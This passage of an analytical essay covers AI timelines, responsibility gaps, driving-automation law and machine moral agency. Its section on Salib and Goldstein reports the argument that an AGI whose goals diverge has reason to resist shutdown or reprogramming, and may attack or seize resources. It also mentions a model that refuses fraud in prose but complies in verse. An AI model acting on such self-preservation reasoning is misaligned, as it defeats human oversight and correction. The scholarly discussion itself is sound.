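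*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) addresses the hardware objection more directly. AI models and 24 human experts chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best human attempt on each task. At that ratio, a laboratory could get the same result with about 43% of the hardware. AI's efficiency on the test had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

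If these gains carry over to the largest models, a shortage of hardware would slow automated research less than critics expect. Results from eight tasks cannot establish that the gains carry over, and frontier experiments may require different judgement. Luuk's ceiling would also limit the gains, because once a system nearly always picks the best experiment, improving its choices can add little.

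Forecasters read the evidence very differently. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. On that view, little more than a year might separate today's systems from something close to superintelligence.

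In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and DeepMind's steady index is a reason not to generalise from it. Progress in 2025 was also slower than in the group's own scenario. But AI has since outpaced most forecasts in mathematics, which makes a long delay harder to assume. The evidence shows that AI already does much of the work of AI research, but not yet that growth would keep accelerating without more people and hardware. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out such growth within a few years, and even Erdil's forecast gives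 a one-in-five chance of an explosion before 2029.

### The last point at which people can act

Suppose a safeguard takes two years to put in place, counting the time to pass a law and train inspectors. If superintelligence arrives five years after AGI, a legislature can wait for AGI and still finish three years early. If the gap is six months, the legislature must start 18 months before AGI arrives. A duty that began with AGI would then come too late, even if everyone agreed on the day AGI arrived. Responsibility for controlling superintelligence would fall largely on people still dealing with less capable systems.

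Those people would have to act on forecasts, so they need signs they can observe in advance. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or completes several-week software projects by itself. Laboratories are best placed to track this but may not want to share the results with competitors or regulators, and withholding them would make it harder for everyone else to foresee rapid gains.

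Human control may weaken before AGI arrives. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. The last effective chance to intervene might therefore come when a company hands its research over to AI, whatever tier that AI belongs to. Shah and colleagues would also use AI to speed up safety work, which could in practice give a laboratory more time. Faster research would help less with measures that depend on the physical world. One AI might design a vaccine as fast as another designs a virus, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient, while the virus spreads by itself.

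The growth model gives a rough idea of how early people would have to start work on safeguards. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, the time left before the model's limit is about 7.7 times the current doubling time. Work on a safeguard that takes two years to put in place would have to begin while each doubling still took at least about three months. At λ = 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the time left is about 2.2 times the current doubling time. Work on the same safeguard would have to begin while each doubling still took 11 months, and earlier still if superintelligence arrived well before the limit.

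## Human responsibility as systems act more on their own

People could lose effective control over AI systems well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Whether they would still be to blame for what the systems did depends mainly on whether they could in practice have acted differently (control) and whether they could reasonably have foreseen the result (knowledge). Porter and colleagues draw these two conditions from a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. If control and knowledge both weaken gradually as systems act more on their own, blame might fade gradually too.

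### Control and knowledge

Loss of control can be abrupt or gradual, depending on how much human performance varies. An operator who always needs 45 seconds to stop a faulty payment loses control all at once when an AI agent starts completing payments in less time than that. But real operators vary in speed. If this one needs anywhere from 30 to 60 seconds, with every time equally likely, they can stop all faulty payments by an agent that takes 60 seconds, 73% if it takes 52 and 47% if it takes 44. The share they can stop falls gradually as the agent gets faster, even though they either stop each payment in time or don't.

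Blame for a particular payment depends on how much control a person had over that payment. An operator who was too slow to stop it, through no fault of their own, had no control over it, even if they would have caught half of the others. But a manager who knew that the operator would miss 53% of the faults had full control over the decision to run the agent anyway.

In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener doubts that a manager's decision to risk using an AI system is always enough for blame. If the manager had good reasons to use the system and was neither negligent nor reckless, taking the risk may not make the manager morally responsible for the harm. Kiener also notes that so many people help develop and use AI that each may have only marginal control over what it does.

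A carmaker might know only that automated cars sometimes hit people, or it might know more specifically that one of its models often fails to brake for parked vehicles. Kiener suggests that blame requires knowledge more specific than the general fact, and that AI makes such knowledge hard to get. For example, Google's image-recognition model Inception v3 can base one decision on more than 20 million parameters, too many for anyone to examine.

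Still, testing can show what a system tends to do, even if it doesn't explain how. A company whose cars have driven themselves for millions of miles may predict their failures better than it could when human drivers corrected every mistake. As its systems become more autonomous, a company could therefore know more about how they behave but have less control over them.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

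Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. His argument starts from the control condition, which holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from.

The next premise is that an ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

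Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and someone loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay, because the lift had adjusted its program to the traffic in the building.

Matthias adds that such errors are unavoidable. A machine that learns by trial and error must try some things that turn out badly, so its mistakes are not manufacturing defects. Human supervisors can't always catch them, since some machines work too fast and others have information that their supervisors lack. Matthias also assumes that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible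 for them.

Matthias describes the programmer's loss of control as "not sudden but gradual". Programmers who write every instruction can find and fix every error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, programmers no longer determine the order in which the program runs, but they can still read and correct the rules. They can judge a neural network only by testing it, and if it keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. A software agent may also act where its maker cannot observe it.

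The responsibility gap begins where nobody has "enough" control, which implies a threshold, however vague. As machines become harder to control, human control over more of their actions falls below that threshold. The gap can then widen slowly across society, even if each action is either inside or outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument without a threshold: the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

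The argument is weakest on prediction. Matthias considers a manufacturer that knows 97% of its lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, but dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee against errors. Yet people are often responsible for risks they know only statistically. A company that knows one in 10,000 of its brakes will fail can't predict which driver will crash, but it still has to justify selling them. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warnings. The responsibility gap is therefore probably smaller than Matthias suggests. It mainly covers harm that occurs after everyone involved has tested the system, given warnings and taken reasonable precautions.

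### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reached a stronger conclusion about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners, but they do not justify it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

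Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise the combatants treat their enemies like vermin. When an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong targets, he thinks its programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army that this might happen, or if the weapon learned to make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that might miss, but can't fairly be held responsible because the weapon, unlike an artillery shell, chose its own targets. The machine can't be held responsible either, because nobody could make it suffer by punishing it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

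On Sparrow's account, the risk of blaming officers for decisions they did not control grows as weapons become more autonomous, and "at some point" blaming them is no longer fair. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their officers do not control them but not mature enough to bear full moral responsibility. The range between officers' control and full moral responsibility has no sharp boundary at either end, so there may be no particular improvement that moves a weapon into it.

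Sparrow's conclusion depends on no one being responsible at all. If the officer's share of the blame only shrank, someone would still be responsible and the weapon might meet his requirement. The argument makes it plausible that responsibility shrinks, but gives less reason to think that none is left.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that a weapon could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. On this view, a weapon is either a tool whose use people are responsible for or an agent responsible for itself, with only one boundary between the two. Child soldiers count against this view, since a ten-year-old can decide to shoot someone without being fully to blame.

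Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but Sparrow expects armed forces to abandon the requirement. Enemies can jam the radio link to the human operator, and air combat may soon be too fast for a person to respond in time. Once one country has weapons that do not wait for approval, others have a strong incentive to follow. A gradual increase in the speed of combat could therefore lead to an abrupt loss of human control, when commanders decide that waiting for approval is too risky.

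Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not be enough. Sparrow describes research on systems that analyse a fighter pilot's radar data and display each object as an icon marked friend or foe. The pilot still chooses whether to fire, but if the icon is wrong, the pilot lacks the knowledge needed to choose well.

### Several gaps, or none

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap occurs when nobody deserves blame for a harm. A moral accountability gap occurs when the people involved can't explain what they and the system did, and a public accountability gap occurs when officials can't give citizens such an explanation. An active responsibility gap occurs when designers and users lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their obligations.

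These gaps can open at different times. If a clerk relies on an opaque program to decide who gets a welfare benefit, officials may be unable to explain a refusal even though the clerk could have overruled it. Explanations can be more or less complete, and engineers can be more or less aware of their duties, so most of these gaps would probably widen gradually. The culpability gap has a clearer starting point because it opens when there is no longer anyone who deserves any blame.

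Johannes Himmelreich denies that commanders lose control in the way Sparrow's argument requires. An officer still decides whether to deploy the weapon, and if the officer had kept it on the ground, it would not have killed those soldiers. This control does not shrink as the weapon makes more of the later decisions, so on this view there is no responsibility gap as long as a person gives the order. The reply is less convincing about knowledge, because the officer may have had no reason to expect the weapon to attack soldiers who were surrendering.

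Daniel Tigard also argues that there is no responsibility gap, because people hold one another responsible by demanding explanations, assigning blame or insisting on changes, and they can adapt these practices to new technology. Responsibility would then change gradually as the practices changed. But the adjustment could take years, and in the meantime some victims might find nobody willing to answer to them.

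Others accept that there may be gaps but think people can close them by choice. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to take responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. This guarantees that someone will be held responsible, but that person may be punished for acts they could not control, which Sparrow considers a grave injustice.

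Kiener makes a less demanding proposal, that people could make themselves answerable for harm that AI causes, even after it has happened. Being answerable, in Kiener's sense, means owing others an explanation, which doesn't by itself imply blame. Whether people promise to accept blame or only to explain, their responsibility changes abruptly when they make the promise. The change need not depend on the system's ability, since a company could accept responsibility for a simple chatbot and refuse it for a superintelligence.

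### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues apply the control and knowledge conditions to an imaginary accident. A remote operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it will hit a crewed ship unless it changes course. Before the operator can act, the connection fails and the cargo ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining heavily, and the cargo ship's cameras are covered in salt because nobody has maintained them properly. Its collision-avoidance system can't identify the other ship in time. The other crew expect the cargo ship to follow the rules for avoiding collisions, and by the time they realise it won't turn, they can't get out of the way. Several of them die.

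When the connection is lost, the operator immediately loses control of the steering, even though the ship's AI is no more capable than it was a moment earlier. Porter and colleagues conclude that the failure to steer away is not morally attributable to the operator. But the operator might still have been able to prevent the collision by warning the other crew, and could deserve blame for not doing so.

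The ship's owner, by contrast, could have had the cameras cleaned before the voyage, since salt builds up over time. The owner could probably also have foreseen that dirty cameras would make a collision more likely whenever the ship was operating autonomously. The manufacturer decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe enough to install, knowing that such a system can't classify every obstacle correctly. Porter and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that this weakness might cause a fatal collision.

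The operator's responsibility did not pass to the machine when the connection failed. The failure increased the importance of earlier decisions for which the owner and manufacturer might be to blame. But a court might not divide liability in proportion to fault. Tracing the AI's error to a particular company could be extremely complicated, so the families might sue over the cameras instead, because that case would be easier to prove.

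### Six levels of driving automation

Cars are a better test than imaginary ships because people already share the driving with software. SAE International's engineering standard J3016 divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
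| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Driver, when the system requests it |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The system takes over steering and speed in steps between levels 0 and 2 of driving automation, but the driver must still watch the road. Even at level 2, the driver must notice hazards and correct the car without waiting for a warning. At level 3, the whole duty to watch the road passes to the system while it is on. The driver may look away but must be ready to take over when alerted.

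The levels describe how the system and the driver divide the work, not how well the system drives. In principle, two cars could make equally few mistakes on the same motorway and still be at different levels. One would be at level 2 because its manufacturer tells the driver to watch, and the other at level 3 because its manufacturer does not. The duty to watch can therefore change abruptly even if the software improves gradually.

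This duty would be hard to transfer gradually. A driver who watches the road half the time can't reliably catch the system's errors. Supervision also becomes harder as the system improves. If a level 2 car makes one serious mistake every 50,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year must stay alert for an average of five years to catch one. Few people could do that, so the role would probably fail Porter and colleagues' requirement that a responsibility be achievable. The most difficult stage may come when the system is too reliable to hold a supervisor's attention but not yet reliable enough to run unsupervised.

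Level 3 reduces this problem but creates another when the driver has to take over. Porter and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect people to take over instantly, and note that drivers often have too little time to respond effectively. A driver who was legitimately looking away could then take the blame for a crash they had no real chance to prevent.

### A legal line in Great Britain

Great Britain put the transfer of responsibility into law with the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, although the Act's main rules have not yet taken effect. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it is designed to travel without anyone controlling it or watching in order to intervene, and can do so safely and legally. The government would authorise vehicles that pass. The Act does not use the SAE levels, but its threshold roughly matches the one between levels 2 and 3.

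*Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the British transport safety group PACTS, explains that each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A vehicle that can drive itself for only part of a journey also needs a user-in-charge, a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving. The vehicle can issue a transition demand, which gives that person a limited time to take over.

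While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from the way it drives. Suppose the car approaches roadworks that it can't handle and gives the user ten seconds to take over. If it runs a red light after eight seconds, the user has committed no offence. After twelve seconds, the user would normally have lost this protection. The Act tries to make the handover fair by requiring a transition period long enough for the user to take control and a vehicle that can deal safely with a user who does not respond.

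The company takes over responsibility only for the driving. According to PACTS, the user-in-charge remains responsible for things like the vehicle's roadworthiness and maintenance. The protection applies only to criminal offences. Compensation is covered by an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes insurers pay victims of crashes that automated vehicles cause while driving themselves.

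Responsibility for the driving can also shift during a journey. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains that the government authorises particular features and specifies the locations and circumstances in which each one passes the test for self-driving. A car might therefore count as self-driving on a motorway but not in a town. Its owner could stop being responsible for the driving when the car joins the motorway and become responsible again when it leaves, many times a week, without any change in the software.

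Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government cannot authorise any vehicles until a statement of safety principles is in force. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reported that the core aim was for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, and CMS expected the full scheme to take effect in the second half of 2027. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026).

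### A Florida jury's percentages

The Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility instead of transferring it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that on 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to find a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

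The Tesla had Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control, collision warnings and help staying in lane. Autopilot is a level 2 system on the SAE scale, so the driver still had to watch the road. Tesla maintained that it never intended Autopilot to replace a driver's attention, but the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) pointed out that the company's own descriptions of the features made bold claims.

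In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67%. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of this $129 million was about $42.6 million. Each additional percentage point of fault would have cost Tesla another $1.29 million, so this part of the award was smooth in Kolber's sense.

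The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate victims, and these did not depend on Tesla's percentage of fault as the compensatory damages did. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to justify punishment. If the appeal court agreed and changed nothing else, Tesla would owe about $42.6 million instead of $242.6 million, and its share of the fault would still be 33%.

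The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), so the percentages may be overturned. The Chamber, a business group that supports Tesla in the case, argues that the verdict would wrongly expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt non-standard features.

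The contrast with Great Britain arises partly because the British rule concerns criminal offences, whereas the Florida case was a civil claim for damages. British courts can also divide civil damages between several wrongdoers. The British rule would not have protected McGee anyway, because Autopilot required him to watch the road.

The contrast also reflects a practical difference between duties and compensation. Drivers need to know in advance whether they may look away, and telling them to do a set percentage of the watching would not help. After a crash, however, a court can divide damages between the driver and the manufacturer in any proportion. The same improvement in driving software could therefore justify an abrupt change in the driver's duties but only a gradual change in how much each party pays.

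A clear line between automated driving and driver assistance helps only if drivers know which kind of system they are using. Britain plans to restrict how companies market automated vehicles from 7 January 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) says the apparent aim is to separate cars that can drive without human monitoring from those that only assist a driver. If a company encourages drivers to believe they may look away when they may not, it weakens their supervision of the car, so there is a stronger case for holding the company partly responsible.

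The British approach would be harder to apply to general-purpose AI agents. A motorway feature does one task in limited conditions, but an agent might write software, answer letters and make payments within the same hour. Regulators could still authorise it to do particular tasks without supervision, much as Utah's pilots cover particular treatments. Supervisors' duties would then end one task at a time, perhaps long before the system counted as AGI for some tasks and long afterwards for others.

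## Whether a machine could become responsible, and by what steps

If people stop being answerable for what an AI system does, the system itself might have to answer for it. It would then have to be a moral agent, something that can deserve praise or blame. Moral agency differs from moral status, which concerns what others owe someone. A newborn baby has moral status, but nobody blames it for crying. People blame companies for pollution, though few think a company can suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "patient" for whoever an action affects. An AI system could become a responsible agent without being a patient that can suffer, or become such a patient long before anyone could fairly blame it.

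### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor describes four kinds of ethical agent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions do good or harm, even a watch that helps its owner arrive on time. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out, has safeguards built into its design. An explicit ethical agent can recognise ethical considerations in many situations and work out what to do when they conflict. Moor's example is a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and decides whom to help first. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). Ordinary adults are the main example.

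Moor accepts that implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes differ only in degree. A robot might make good ethical decisions in some areas and poor ones in others, so its competence could improve gradually. That improvement would not necessarily lead to full agency, because a robot could keep making better decisions without ever becoming conscious. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor suggests that people could hold a lesser agent causally responsible and repair it. Blame would start only with full agency, which neither narrow AI, AGI nor superintelligence guarantees, because even a superintelligence without consciousness would still be an explicit ethical agent.

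A machine's ethical impact can also change abruptly while the machine stays the same. Moor imagines a program with the millennium bug. It stores years as two digits, so it treats 2000 as earlier than 1999. The program is useful until the end of 1999 and harmful afterwards, though its programmers made the mistake years earlier.

Moor doubts that a robot needs consciousness to make ethical decisions, since a chess program can play well without it. Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms are like philosophers' zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. On this view, something that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict it. Without feelings it can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. The chess comparison is a good reply on whether a machine can choose well, but it is less convincing about blame, which depends partly on why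 an agent acted.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's three weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. Agency would then have a single boundary, but machines might still approach it slowly if consciousness comes in degrees.

### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) avoid the dispute about consciousness by separating moral agency from responsibility. They require agents to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A thermostat is interactive because it responds when the room cools. With a timer, it is also autonomous in their sense, because it can change state without an outside stimulus. If it learns the household's habits and revises its own schedule, it is adaptable. It could then count as a moral agent, since it might harm a frail person by leaving them in the cold.

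Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer uses to describe it. A resident who sees only the temperature sees a thermostat that changes its own rules. An engineer who reads the learning program sees fixed rules that produce new schedules. The thermostat may therefore be an agent under the first description but not the second.

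Floridi and Sanders also treat morality as a threshold on observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is a minimum of 16°C, a thermostat is evil whether it lets the room fall to 15.9°C once or lets it freeze every night. The rule is bumpy in Kolber's sense. But "evil" here does not mean blameworthy, because these agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

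*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. As with Matthias's lift, the answer depends on what the designer could foresee and control, not only on the agent's adaptability.

*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) adds a three-part Responsibility Index to Moor's scheme. The index classifies systems by complexity, autonomy and predictability. It links complexity to the European Union AI Act's duties on risk management, autonomy to those on human oversight, and predictability to those on making systems interpretable and traceable. The index has no numerical scale, and Czyszczoń acknowledges that its thresholds still need empirical work.

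All three factors can vary by degree, but the index is mainly a guide to what people must do. Highly autonomous, unpredictable systems require the strictest oversight. Human duties therefore grow as the machine becomes harder to control, which is when Matthias thought people might stop being responsible.

### Responsibility that rises with responsiveness to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a process that responds to reasons, such as ordinary deliberation. Coates and Swenson (2012) explain in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* that this requires both receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them.

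To be receptive, the process must enable the person to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but does not object to $2,000 has not grasped the reason. To be reactive, the process need only lead the person to act differently in at least one possible situation where there is sufficient reason to do so.

For Fischer and Ravizza, these conditions set a minimum for responsibility, and only blameworthiness has degrees. Coates and Swenson argue that responsibility also has degrees above that minimum. In their example, Marcia and Thomas each fail to collect a friend from the airport, Marcia because depression makes it hard for her to leave the sofa and Thomas because he wants to watch a film. Both would get up if the building caught fire, so both meet the minimum. But Thomas might have gone if something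 duller had been on television, while only something drastic would have moved Marcia. Coates and Swenson conclude that Thomas is more responsible, because less would have to change for him to respond to a good reason.

An AI system could meet these conditions gradually, but jaggedness would make its progress hard to judge. A model that refuses to help with fraud when asked in prose but agrees when asked in verse does not recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. Reactivity can also be misleading. Changing one word in a request might make the model refuse, but the refusal shows responsiveness only if the change gives it a reason to refuse.

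The account has difficulty with people who are bad at recognising moral reasons. A bigot may not see any reason to treat others equally, yet many people think bigots deserve more blame, not less. Coates and Swenson reply that responsibility depends on more than how receptive someone is to reasons at the time. For example, people may be responsible for having let themselves become unreceptive.

### A single step followed by a plateau

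A different model comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called being inside a circle a range property, because every point inside the circle is equally inside it, however close it is to the centre. He proposed that everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good is entitled to equal justice. Ian Carter, in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), argued that respecting people includes refusing to measure how far above the minimum they are.

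Rawls and Carter used their model to explain what people are owed, so applying it to responsibility goes beyond their purpose. This extension has some appeal, since the same criminal law applies to wise and foolish adults.

Suppose someone could measure responsiveness to reasons on a scale where the minimum for responsibility is 40 and a typical adult scores 100. The table compares the two models, taking a typical adult's responsibility as 100%. In the graded model, responsibility rises in a straight line from zero at the minimum.

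| Responsiveness | Graded model | Range-property model |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0% | 0% |
| 41 | 2% | 100% |
| 70 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 267% | 100% |

The numbers only illustrate the shape of each model, because Coates and Swenson do not think anyone can compare possible situations mechanically. A mixed model is also possible, in which responsibility is proportional to the whole score once someone passes the minimum. Responsibility would then jump from zero to 40% at the minimum and rise smoothly after that.

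### Children and companies

A growing child's moral responsibility fits the graded model better. Coates and Swenson compare two shop robbers, 14-year-old Alexandra and 37-year-old Davis. Either would have stopped if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive to that reason. But Alexandra has less experience with moral reasons and understands them less well, which makes her less responsible. Her understanding will improve over years, without becoming complete at any particular age.

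The law holds children responsible in steps. In England and Wales, a child under 10 can't be guilty of a crime. Courts generally treat older children more leniently than adults, and the main adult rules begin at 18. After that, more experience doesn't bring more legal capacity, so a 45-year-old has no more than a 25-year-old. The law therefore combines the gradual and abrupt models, even though a child's abilities develop gradually throughout.

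A company becomes a legal person on the day it is registered. From then on people can sue it, whether it has one employee or 100,000. This is closer to the range-property model, except that the threshold is a formality rather than a level of ability.

Moral judgements of companies are more graded. A company that collects safety reports and can redesign its products in response is more responsive to reasons than one whose managers never see them. But under a simple version of the graded model, a company could then reduce its responsibility by not collecting reports. As with the bigot, the company may be to blame for its own ignorance. AI developers could create the same problem by building systems that ignore moral reasons, and they would be to blame for that design.

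### Ability beyond the human level

The models differ most over superintelligence. On the range-property model, any machine above the minimum is as responsible as an adult, so moving from AGI to superintelligence adds no responsibility. On the graded model, responsibility could keep rising past the human level, but it is hard to say what 267% of an adult's responsibility would mean. A driver who deliberately runs a red light seems fully to blame, and a driver twice as intelligent who did the same would not obviously deserve twice as much blame.

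Greater ability could still make an agent responsible for more things. A doctor at the scene of an accident can foresee and prevent harm that other bystanders can't, so the doctor may be to blame for more of what goes wrong. A superintelligence might foresee hundreds of effects of a decision where a person would foresee three, so it could knowingly cause harm that a person would cause only by accident. If it were a moral agent, it would be responsible for more outcomes as its foresight grew, and there is no reason to expect a jump at the boundary of superintelligence.

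Fly (2025) argues in *The Ethical Event Horizon* that an agent's intelligence also limits which ethical implications it can understand. People can hold only about four chunks of information in working memory, so they rely on simple norms and look mainly at immediate causes and effects. In the trolley problem, a person must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. A superintelligence might also trace the decades of budgets and maintenance decisions that led to the emergency, and predict how each choice would later affect institutions.

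Fly describes the "event horizon" as a boundary that moves outward as intelligence increases, although the name suggests a sharp one. Fly leaves open whether seeing further would give a superintelligence better moral judgement or only more information. Understanding suffering, for example, might depend on being vulnerable to it.

The evidence for the horizon is indirect. Fly cites a study in which mental load and time pressure reduced the share of utilitarian choices (those favouring the greatest total benefit) from about 93% to 70%. This shows that such pressure affects people's choices, but not that the utilitarian choices were better or that some moral considerations are beyond human understanding. Fly also accepts that researchers would struggle to identify considerations they could not themselves understand.

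If Fly is right, people might become worse at holding a machine responsible as it becomes more capable of being responsible. Moor suggests testing a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. That could work for a machine roughly as capable as the people judging it. But a superintelligence might persuade them with a bad justification or fail to make them understand a good one. They would then have little basis for deciding whether it deserved blame or had an excuse.

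### Private-law rights for AGI

A machine could have legal duties without being a moral agent, as companies do. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose giving AGIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. They define AGI by what a system can do and do not require it to be conscious. Their proposal is meant to protect people from conflict with AGIs whose goals differ from human ones.

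Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If only 40% of its goals overlap with the developer's, the developer has good reason to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%. The first system then has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once someone has shut it down or reprogrammed it. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts people and AGIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, although both would be better off at peace.

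Trade could change the incentives. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| What the two sides do | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 8 each |
| Only one attacks | Attacker 4, other side 0 | Attacker 4, other side 0 |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, a side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. With trade, a side that expects peace gets 8 by keeping it and only 4 by attacking. But with these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace depends on each side expecting it from the other.

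Contracts make trade possible because each side can enforce the other's promises. People might offer an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment. A single contract not to destroy each other would not work, because the wronged side might not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on a long series of small exchanges, which would give each side a growing interest in the other's survival.

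They reject two simpler proposals. Imposing duties alone would not deter an AGI that already expected people to shut it down, because it would have little more to lose. A right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful. But once an AGI has property and contracts, a court can threaten to take something it needs for its goals. That threat would make many legal duties enforceable, including duties not to commit fraud or violence.

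The argument may be stronger for AGI than for superintelligence, since peace depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that is better at every task could gain by hiring people. If an hour of its computing time earns $1,000 in research, it would rather pay someone $50 for a simple task than spend the hour on it. But the gain from hiring people shrinks if the AI can obtain more computing power cheaply. A superintelligence might also gain more by seizing people's resources than by trading for them.

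A developer could also use an AI to avoid paying for harm. Suppose an AI with $50,000 causes $10 million of damage. If it alone is liable, the victims recover 0.5% of their losses. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the developer liable as well or by requiring insurance. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that AIs might use their new rights to gain power, but expect the incentives for peace to outweigh this danger.

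### Keeping responsibility with people

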